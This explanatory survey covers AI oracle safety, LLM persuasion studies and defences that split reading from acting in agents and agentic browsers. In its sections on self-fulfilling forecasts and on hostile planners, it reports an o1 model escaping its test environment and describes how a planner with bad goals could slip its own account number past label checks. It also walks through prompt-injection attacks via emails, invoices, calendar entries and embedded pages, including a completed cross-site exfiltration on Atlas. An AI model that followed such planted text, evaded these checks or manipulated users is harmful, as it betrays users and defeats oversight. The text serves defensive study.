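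Those numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either quantity. The 2026 paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many false assurances of safety that all fit together. If a plot needed 40 separate errors, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 40 would be $10^{-40}$. But the errors might not be independent. A single hidden goal inside the network could produce all 40, which is the case people worry about. Bengio and colleagues answer that the training objective would penalise the coordinated wrong predictions such a network would have to make, and that nothing in training would steer towards them. The argument therefore depends on whether $C$ is small, which the paper supports with arguments rather than experiments.

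The argument also doesn't cover the harm that a single accidental error can cause, such as when Alice's scaffold relies on a wrong prediction that deleting the login code is harmless. It doesn't address misuse by people, prompt injection or the safety of agents built around the predictor either. The paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give an algorithm for it.

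Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "now very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible. His nonprofit, LawZero, was still building one in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The short-term plan from 2025 is to adapt an existing frontier model into a safety check. Such a model has already learned by imitating people, and usually from rewards too, so the 2026 bound wouldn't cover it.

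### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

An honest predictor can still affect the world through its predictions. Suppose customers will rush to withdraw their money if a respected oracle puts the probability of a run on their bank at 50% or more. A run happens 99% of the time if the oracle announces such a figure, and 5% of the time if it announces a lower one. Both 5% and 99% would therefore be accurate predictions, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should announce.

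Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. When an event has probability $p$ and the oracle says $p$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. An oracle scored on published answers would therefore announce 99% and bring down the bank, even without any aim of harming it, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than a probable survival.

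A counterfactual oracle would give the probability of a bank run if nobody heard the forecast. A figure of 5% would still be correct after publication. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. A second copy of the system could also withhold answers likely to sway events such as elections.

In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can inspect. If none would, it picks the one that comes closest. Using explicit rules is more honest, since somebody has to decide whether the bank survives, but it means that a supposedly passive forecasting system contains a rule for choosing between futures.

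### People as the oracle's hands

How much an answering system can change depends on how far people go along with it. Several large experiments have measured how far people go along with language models in conversation.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants, including a control group that received no persuasion, rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. A conversation with a model moved people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message by the same model did. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had initially disagreed.

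Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate. These results suggest that manipulation is hard to filter out of an oracle's answers, because the persuasive part is the information that people asked for.

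The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring arguments to a person makes them more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. Without those facts, the model did about as well as a person.

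Alice's decisions about code are very different from political opinions. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant experiment, in which 1,242 people in the US took a quiz for money, some alone and some while chatting with an adviser. The adviser was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for being persuasive, and tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with people who had no adviser.

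| Adviser | Steering towards right answers | Steering towards wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12 points | −15 points |
| Paid human | +8 points | −8 points |

The quiz takers had money at stake and could ignore the advice, which is roughly Alice's position when she reads an answer. A dishonest model still lowered their scores by 15 points, almost twice as much as a dishonest human did. So a person who carries out a system's suggestions is an unreliable reference monitor, even against a model from 2024.

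None of this shows that a model could talk a trained operator into releasing it. The participants were online volunteers with little to lose, the conversations were short, and moving a slider is easier than disobeying a security rule. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the results measure ability rather than what a model would do unprompted. But an assistant that works with Alice for a year has far more opportunities to persuade her than a model in a short chat, and only one attempt has to succeed. She is safest where she can check an answer without the assistant's help, for instance by running her own tests on a patch.

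### Why oracles get tools

Even a perfectly safe oracle must compete with agents that do the work themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose for two reasons. Agents are worth more economically because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and execute each step. They will also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own actions can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think.

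A reasonable reply to the claim about intelligence is that a large passive model could supply most of the intelligence, with a small agent on top, because learning to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into knowledge. Bengio and colleagues add that scientific work doesn't need an agent to choose experiments, because a system can work out from its probabilities which experiment would be most informative. But anyone who makes this reply concedes the economic point, because the combined system is still an agent and could, for example, delete someone's files.

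*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about planning. Suppose Alice asks an AI for the best plan to keep her code secure with the resources she has. Those resources include the AI itself, which works faster than her team and at all hours, so the best plan may well be to give it permission to merge code. The AI could recommend this without any ambition, just by answering her question correctly. Alice can refuse, but she would knowingly be accepting a worse plan, and her competitors may not do the same.

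*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The objection applies less directly to the 2026 Scientist AI design, which would forbid that kind of training. But the design still depends on a predictor trained under that restriction being good enough for people to choose it, which nobody has yet shown.

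Users can also give an oracle the ability to act. Suppose Alice's oracle suggests 200 commands a day, and she takes 30 seconds to read and type each one. She could avoid these 100 minutes of dull work with a short script that sends each answer to the command line and the result back to the oracle. Every command the oracle writes would then run with Alice's permissions, even though the model hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 about this loop, in which a program keeps asking what an agent would do next and then does it.

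## Experiments with agents whose reading and acting are separated

If a script carries out an oracle's answers, the oracle is an agent again and can do anything its user can. A less drastic arrangement uses different models for reading and acting. Researchers have built several agents this way and counted how many tasks they finish and how many attacks succeed.

### Two models instead of one

In April 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed the *Dual LLM pattern*, which uses two large language models (LLMs). The planner takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never sees text from an untrusted source. When a tool returns such text, ordinary software stores it and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The *quarantined* model can read the text and answer questions about it, but has no tools. The planner can pass the name to the quarantined model or to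 a tool, and the software then replaces the name with the text.

An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only a model that can't carry it out. The email can still corrupt that model's answers, so the software has to limit what goes back to the planner. In Willison's version, the planner is allowed to see answers from a short fixed list, such as the email's category.

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, two systems that add labels to this pattern. To compare them, suppose Alice tells her assistant to send the contract to the address in Bob's latest email. Only she and Bob may read the contract.

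CaMeL settles the whole plan first:

1. The planner turns Alice's request into a short program. The program fetches Bob's latest email, has the quarantined model find an address in it, fetches the contract and sends the contract to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program, and the planner sees none of the values.
3. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities, but they work more like labels.)
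4. Before the contract goes out, a policy for the sending tool checks that the address belongs to somebody who may read it.

If Bob's email contains an order to delete the login code, the order has no effect, because the planner finished the program before anything read the email. A false address is more dangerous. The program still runs as planned but tries to send the contract to the wrong person, and whether it succeeds depends on step 4. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees rest on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

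FIDES decides one step at a time:

1. The planner fetches the email. The software labels the text untrusted and hides it behind a name. It hides only data that would change the planner's own label, so the planner sees other results directly.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for an address. The answer derives from the email, so it is untrusted too and stays hidden.
3. The planner fetches the contract, which the software also hides because of its short list of readers, and asks to send it to the hidden address.
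4. A policy engine outside the model checks the call. The trusted action rule doesn't allow it, because the address comes from untrusted text. The permitted flow rule does allow it if the address is Bob's. Otherwise the system refuses or asks Alice.

The two systems give the same result on this request, but differ if Alice says "do what Bob's email asks". CaMeL's planner can't write a program for that, because the steps depend on an email it will never read. FIDES's planner can *inspect* the hidden email, but doing so adds the text to its context and makes that context untrusted. The assistant can still send Bob a document he is allowed to read, but if he asks for a change to the login code, it can draft the change and can't merge it without Alice's approval.

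Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls completes it regardless of what the tools return, and *data-dependent* otherwise. An agent that never inspects anything can do only data-independent tasks, with some help from the quarantined model.

### Two test sets

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks. Its 97 tasks cover four settings: banking, the chat service Slack, travel and office work. Each attack plants text in something a tool will return, such as an email or web page. Version 1.2.2 combines the tasks and attacks into 949 cases. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

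WASP tests web-browsing agents on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker's text, placed in a forum post or a GitLab issue, either states the attacker's goal or tells the agent to click a link that contains it. Combining these two forms of attack text with 21 attacker goals and two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, gives 84 cases.

Neither set closely resembles an office. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that research on splitting agents into parts mostly tests generic prompt injections in simplified environments and often leaves out risks specific to the web, file systems and databases. They also examined six open-source agents in use, none of which tracked labels.

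### Counting interruptions as well as tasks

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against it, as they did against every other planner that Costa and colleagues tried, so hiding untrusted text is not enough by itself to stop attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding untrusted text reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

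The usual complaint about such systems is that they finish fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, put the loss at up to 30% in the original AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and FIDES. They argue that the comparison is unfair. In real use, developers make an unprotected agent ask a person before it does anything consequential. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, makes read-only calls by itself and asks before making others. The earlier tests counted a protected agent's task as failed as soon as it needed a person, but let the unprotected agent act as if someone had approved everything.

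They therefore count the interruptions. In a run of task $i$, let $v_i$ be the number of tool calls that the rules don't allow and a person would have to approve. With $n$ tasks,

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \le k\,\}\big|, \qquad \text{load} = \sum_{i \text{ completed}} v_i.$$

TCR@$k$ is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ human interventions each, and the load is the total number of interventions on completed tasks. If Alice's assistant completes four tasks out of five, with 0, 0, 1 and 10 interventions, then TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60%, TCR@10 is 80% and the load is 11. If the task with 10 interventions is the email with ten jobs in it, one endorsement can replace the ten approvals, which raises TCR@1 to 80% and reduces the load to 2.

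Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia to do well on these measures. It runs on top of FIDES and leaves the enforcement unchanged. Prudentia tells the planner the rules and its current label, and gives it a planning tool that it is supposed to call before inspecting hidden data. In that call, the planner explains why it needs to inspect the data and lists the calls it will make afterwards. If none of those later calls needs a trusted context, the planner can read the data without asking the user. Otherwise, it can ask the user to endorse the data first.

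The table compares Prudentia and FIDES with an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call. The figures are averages over five AgentDojo runs without attacks.

| Model | TCR@0: ordinary | TCR@0: FIDES | TCR@0: Prudentia | Load: ordinary | Load: FIDES | Load: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
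| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline results for Prudentia are a gain over FIDES of up to 9 percentage points at $k=0$ (with o3-mini) and a load up to 1.9 times lower (with o4-mini). The results for GPT-5 in the same paper are better, with a gain of almost 16 points and a load 5.7 times lower. With GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures.

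In the GPT-5 row, the gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent also depends heavily on how much help each gets. FIDES is ahead by 22 points when neither gets help and by almost 7 when both get unlimited help. It is behind by 15 points when its result without help (57.1% of tasks completed) is compared with the ordinary agent's result with unlimited approvals (72.3%).

The load excludes failed tasks. FIDES has a very low load with GPT-4o partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks however much help it got, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful run, instead of having people approve requests during the tests.

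The effect on task completion depends heavily on the model. With unlimited approvals, Prudentia's completion rate was about 11 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's with GPT-4o and about 8 points higher with GPT-5. Newer models could plausibly do better still, since the planner has to find a route that avoids the restrictions. With GPT-4o, a task cost only 4 to 6 cents, but that was roughly four to ten times as much as for a simple agent with label checks.

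On WASP the results are cleaner:

| On WASP, across four models and two sites | Ordinary agent | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the attack diverted the agent | 15–61% | 0% |
| Average interventions per task | 1.0–3.7 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 25–73% | 50–85% |

For every model and site, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, which the planted instructions often confused. But WASP's two ordinary tasks, upvoting a post and posting a comment the user has dictated, are the easiest case for a divided agent. An agent can do both without reading the post, so the tasks are data-independent and the planner never had to inspect anything.

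The rules govern tool calls but not the agent's answer to the user, and one of the published AgentDojo runs shows how this could cause harm. The user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner reasons that it will only show the user text, so it reads the calendar entries and the password email without endorsement and finishes with no interventions. However, the calendar entries are untrusted, and an outsider could have planted instructions there about which link to show. The user is likely to click on that link. The mailbox also contains a second email about the password, from an AOL address.

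The ordinary agent asks the user to approve every consequential call. Prudentia doesn't ask when the planner made its decision in a trusted context, because no outsider can have influenced it. That makes sense as a defence against hijacking, but the requests were also the only check on a mistaken or ill-intentioned planner, and with GPT-5 their number fell from 52 to about 7. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mistakes, writing that label rules can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general. How much safety the user loses depends on how carefully they were reading the requests, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them.

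### Yesterday's email

These tests start each task with an empty memory. Real assistants keep memory between tasks, so something an assistant reads one day can do harm the next. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. The user asks the agent to fetch the invoice and keep the details, and the next day says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

The SPA system prevents the planner from seeing both the invoice and the memory of it. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: fetch something from memory, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and repeat. Software tracks the data's labels through every step, including decisions that depend on untrusted data, and rejects the plan before anything runs if a flow breaks the rules. The planner gets no second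 try because an error message could carry an attack. Results are stored in memory with their labels. Later planners see only a description that an earlier planner wrote before the data existed.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. All the tests used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| SPA | Tasks completed: single requests | Attacks succeeding: single requests | Tasks completed: conversations | Attacks succeeding: conversations |
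|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Descriptions were enough for the planner to use the memory. When a request needed an item that an earlier one had stored, the planner fetched it about 90% of the time with label checks and 95% without.

On single requests, the label checks lowered task completion by 24 points and prevented four successful attacks out of 949. These figures make the checks look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, most of AgentDojo's attacks try to redirect the planner, and a plan fixed in advance already defeats those. Second, labels are meant for attacks like the false account number on the invoice, and Girrens and Wang say that their attack tests such delayed harm only weakly. Even when they let later planners see everything in memory, only 0.6% of attacks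 succeeded.

The other reason is the comparison itself, which Kolluri and colleagues object to. SPA has no way to ask a person, so its 29.0% is a TCR@0, while the 53.0% comes from an agent that could do whatever it planned. The label checks rejected about half of the plans, typically because a tool that required trusted input would have received untrusted data. Paying even a genuine invoice breaks that rule, because the account number comes from an outsider. An agent that could ask Alice about the invoice would need only one question to settle whether to pay it.

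Labels also have to persist between conversations. A system that attaches them only to the current conversation loses them when it ends, and later treats text from an invoice as its own trusted notes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three ways untrusted text can reach a sensitive tool call. The text can also arrive reworded, or it can affect only which tool the agent calls and leave no trace in the message itself.

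Their program, NeuroTaint, looks for all three in the agent's logs. It adds a unique marker to untrusted text and searches later calls for that marker. It also looks for shared wording and passages with similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it uses another model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the untrusted text had been neutral. It saves its records between conversations, so it can connect Tuesday's payment to Monday's invoice.

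Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 of their own scenarios. In half of them, untrusted text reached or influenced the sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is about as accurate as chance. On the 40 scenarios where the text affected the agent's decision without appearing in the call, NeuroTaint found 92.5% and FIDES 42.5%.

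Of FIDES's 92 misses, 40 came from four of the 20 agent frameworks, where the version tested raised no alarm at all. Those misses may be due more to how FIDES was connected to the frameworks than to its design, so the results don't show that it misses half of all attacks. The false alarms are partly deliberate, because a system that has to decide before a call runs must assume that anything the agent has read may have influenced the call. For the same reason, FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it doesn't need to detect hidden influence on a decision. Once the planner has read a poisoned search result, its context is untrusted and the trusted action rule refuses the call, whatever caused it. NeuroTaint can be more exact because it works after the run. That is too late to prevent harm, so Cai and colleagues offer a way to investigate incidents and find gaps in the labels.

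### Rules outside the conversation

Many agents have no policy engine, and their developers write the rules into the model's instructions instead. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for privacy in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In their tests, an agent holds one person's private records while another person tries to obtain them through ordinary conversation, without prompt injection. One set of instructions, refined by automated search in an earlier project, told the agent to verify who was asking and wait for the owner's consent before sharing anything.

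Against the attacks from that earlier project, the agent leaked 2–3% of the sensitive items. Shim and colleagues then tried three attacks that don't look like requests for information, for instance by presenting the disclosure as part of shared work. The agent leaked 44–76% of the items because it didn't notice that the rule applied. Another round of refinement lowered the figures only to 40–70%.

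Their alternative, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Code looks up which protected records the agent has read and who would receive the message. If the code can't determine whether the recipient can be trusted, a separate model, which isn't given the conversation, compares the records with the proposed message and returns "safe" or "blocked". Leak rates under the three new attacks fell to between 0.5% and 2.3%. For one of them, removing the interceptor but keeping FlowSeal's instructions to the agent raised the leak rate from 0.5% to 28.4%.

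When one attack was repeated on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the agent leaked 34.7% of the items with a privacy checker whose verdict it could ignore, and none with FlowSeal.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best set of instructions. But some of its safety comes from failing to share information when it should. When the owner was willing to consent, the agent passed on only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61–86% for the other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

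FlowSeal still relies on a model for the final judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless that model errs, and they report that it sometimes misses rephrased information. The model is hard for an outsider to reach because it reads only two texts, but one of them is the agent's own message, so an agent trying to leak information would be writing directly to the model that checks it. Shim and colleagues also describe FIDES as leaving enforcement to the model, though they didn't test it. Their description contradicts Costa and colleagues, whose policy engine is ordinary code.

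Another design leaves models out of the decision entirely. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent needs a signed token for each kind of call. The token names an action and a resource, works only in the current session, and expires after a short time or a set number of uses. In the sample policy for a bank, a transfer token lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer, and the agent must first obtain a token to read the balance. Before issuing the transfer token, a gate outside the model checks where the recipient came from. It accepts a recipient named in Alice's request but rejects one that appears only in an email. This check is needed because the token, unlike a true capability for paying one particular person, doesn't name the recipient.

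The results cover AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an older set with 1,054 attacks:

| Test set and model | Attacks succeeding: without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding: with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack: without | Tasks completed under attack: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
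| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 2 to 7 percentage points, far less than the label checks in SPA did. One reason is that it protects only values marked as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and lets the agent use the rest freely. The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o show the drawback of this approach. Some used values that nobody had marked, some arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted, and some were only meant to make the agent say something, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

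Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and finalised them before the tests, whereas Alice's company won't know next month's requests in advance. Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the policy for each task, let through about as many attacks as AgentCap. When there were no attacks, it completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 78.4% for AgentCap. Each AgentCap figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

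### A planner that is hostile from the start

The zeroes in these tables are impressive, but every one of them is about outsiders.

| System | Attacker | Assumption about the planner |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, FIDES, Prudentia | someone who plants text in what the agent reads | trusted |
| SPA | the same, possibly through an earlier request; also someone who controls a tool | failures of alignment are out of scope |
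| NeuroTaint | someone who can publish web pages, send emails or add to shared databases | an outsider may hijack it; the paper doesn't consider bad goals of its own |
| FlowSeal | someone who asks the agent for private data | wouldn't leak on purpose |
| AgentCap | someone who controls text, tool results or messages from other agents | not trusted to follow the policy |

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner does not protect against a planner with bad goals. SPA's software labels any constant in the plan as trustworthy as the user's request, because the planner has seen only trusted material. A planner trying to steal money could therefore write its own account number into the plan, and the check would accept it as if Alice had typed it.

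Girrens and Wang don't discuss one advantage that planning everything in advance has against a bad planner. The full plan is available in a very simple language before anything happens, so a person or a second program could read it and notice an unfamiliar account number. With FIDES, the next step isn't known until the planner requests it.

AgentCap makes the most suitable assumption, which is that every request from the model is suspect. How much protection this gives depends on the gate's rule for protected values, which the paper describes in two ways. In one description, a protected value must have support in trusted material. In the other, the gate refuses a value only if all its support comes from untrusted material. Both rules stop a hijacked model from using an account number copied from an email, but only the first stops a planner from using a number it made up, because that number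 has no support at all.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. By default, the agent loses permission to write after two refusals, and after three it loses all its tokens and goes into a sandbox. This would hinder a planner that had to learn the policy by trial and error, but not one that already knew it. The closest any of these studies comes to testing a disloyal agent is a set of scripted tests in which AgentCap blocked all nine attempts by agents to exceed authority they had received from another agent or to reuse it in an unrelated session.

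FlowSeal's interceptor runs on every outgoing message, whatever the agent intends, so it should also catch a crude leak by a bad planner, but it has no rule against destructive actions.

A proper test would let an adversary choose every tool call from the first step. When Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien this way, its policies left some of AgentDojo's attacks possible. But FIDES, SPA and AgentCap have all reported stopping every AgentDojo attack.

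## How browsers and coding tools divide reading from acting

A company that sells an agent to millions of people can't write a policy for each of their tasks in advance. The commercial products therefore use coarser rules than the research systems do, covering whole websites, folders or kinds of change. Every product has a way to make exceptions.

The table compares five of these tools. Chrome's auto browse clicks and types on websites for the user. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on a code repository, often with nobody watching. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, and Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer.

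| Product | What the agent can read | What it can change by itself | Who can allow more | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | by design, sites relevant to the task | sites it needs to use for the task | a second model for new sites; the user for purchases and messages | every site the agent may use |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | the repository | nothing until it has exited | whoever writes the workflow | whatever the permitted kinds of change can do |
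| Claude Code in its sandbox | files on the computer | files in the project folder | the user or a model | the project folder |
| Claude Cowork | folders the user selects | those folders, unless they are read-only | the user or an administrator, in advance | those folders and any connected services |
| Codex in its default mode | files on the computer, unless a rule denies it | files in the project folder | the user | the project folder |

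### Chrome's two sets of sites

Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 with the *same-origin policy*. A page from one *origin* (roughly, one website) can't read or alter a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other. A user can therefore keep her bank open in one tab and a dubious site in the next. An agent that works across several sites for her weakens this protection, because a page that hijacks the agent can use it to reach the other sites.

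*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The model may see content from *read-only* origins, and on *read-writable* origins it may also click and type.

Suppose Alice asks the agent to put the ingredients for a recipe in her shopping basket. The recipe site is read-only, the shop is read-writable, and her webmail is in neither set. Instructions planted under the recipe might add unwanted items to the basket, but they couldn't reach her mail. If the recipe page contains an advertisement in an *iframe*, a frame that displays a page from another site, Chrome doesn't send the advertisement to the model.

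If an agent may read $r$ sites and act on $w$ of them, it has $w(r-1)$ ways to carry data from one site into another. With five readable sites, there are 8 ways if two are writable and 20 if all five are. Chrome's sets treat all the data on a site alike. They let anything the agent has read go to any writable site, whereas a label on Alice's contract would let it go only to its authorised readers. If the task needs both her company's document store and her webmail, the sets alone don't stop a hijacked agent from mailing out the wrong document.

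A *gating function* decides which origins belong in the sets. The planner proposes an origin, and the gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. The planner can use pages Alice has shared with it, but it can't add an origin by itself. Chrome also divides calls to the agent's other tools into reads and writes.

The *User Alignment Critic*, a second model built with Gemini, checks each proposed action and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, so a web page can't corrupt it directly. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

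Parker credits the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for Chrome's design. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, but Chrome's planner must read web pages to plan a series of clicks, so it can be hijacked at any step. Chrome instead isolates the critic that checks the planner, which makes the critic part of the trusted computing base even though it is a model and will sometimes be wrong.

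The critic does give some protection that the trusted action rule doesn't. It compares each action with Alice's request, whatever led the planner to propose it, so it might catch a planner that has bad goals even though it has read nothing hostile. I don't expect it to work well against a clever planner, because the critic has less context, and a click on "Confirm" can look right when the details on the page are wrong. Both models are also versions of Gemini, so they may miss the same problems.

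Chrome also limits leaks through web addresses that the model writes by using ordinary code to reject any that aren't already known and public. If a page itself sends the browser to a new origin, a variant of the critic checks the navigation, so that protection depends on a model's judgement.

The user must approve the remaining exceptions. Chrome asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password, which the model never sees directly. Chrome also "will try to" pause before purchases, payments and messages. The wording is hedged because Chrome has to recognise such an action before it can ask about it, and this can fail more easily than checking a site against a list.

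The first release tracked only the read-writable set, so the control on acting came before the control on reading. Google left out the read-only set because it wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

### Seven browsers under test

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in late January and early February 2026. They built web pages about a fictional Alice who likes a different animal on each page. One page mentioned cats and embedded a page from another site that mentioned horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across origins. Other pages tested whether agents read other tabs, hidden text and password fields, and whether they would type into a form.

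| Browser agent | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into pages on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | no | after switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes, if logged in | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no | yes, with auto browse |
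| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes | yes |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no | no |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no | yes, except passwords |

The agents that read embedded pages from other sites are the same ones that can type by themselves, which is a dangerous combination of broad read permission and permission to make changes. Copilot in Edge read other tabs without asking but couldn't act on a page, so a hijacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

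Firefox was the most cautious. Its agent received information about a page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and the user could see the exact text that Firefox sent. This is about as clear as a read permission can be, but it lets the agent do very little.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed an attack on one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. Instructions on a page caused the agent to pass on content from a different site embedded in that page. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking content from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying in practice because many sensitive sites refuse to be embedded, while ordinary pages routinely embed advertisements.

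The simple instructions used in the tests didn't hijack Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet, but all three met the other conditions for the attack. With such an agent, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Claude for Chrome raised a further concern because it can run its own code inside any page. It is a browser extension with access to every site, whereas the browser companies built the other agents into their browsers.

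Memory was another way for information to cross between sites. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list animals from pages that the researchers had visited much earlier. A malicious page could exploit this without any prompt injection. For example, an agent may recognise that a banking site showing a false phone number is fake, but later lose track of where the number came from and give it to the user as the bank's.

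These results show what the agents did, which may be less than they were able to do. When an agent refused, it was often unclear whether the browser's code had blocked the action or the model was reluctant, and a better attack might overcome reluctance. The researchers recorded a "yes" after a single success and a "no" after at least three more failed attempts. They also chose some of the riskier settings, letting Claude for Chrome act without asking and Atlas use logged-in accounts. Browsers also change quickly, and Chrome gained auto browse during the study.

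The companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic and Firefox didn't reply. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report.

OpenAI's reason makes sense if prompt injection is the flaw and reading across sites is just a feature. The study argues instead that browser companies can fix the access an injection would exploit, whereas nobody knows how to make a model immune to injection. The paper recommends that people avoid these browsers for now, although the Roesner and Kohlbrenner website for users only advises caution.

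### What Chrome has changed since

In the tests, Chrome with Gemini read embedded pages from other sites. The full December design would have hidden those pages unless they were relevant to the task. This is consistent with a release that doesn't track the read-only set, but doesn't prove it, because some of the tests only involved asking Gemini about a page, without using auto browse.

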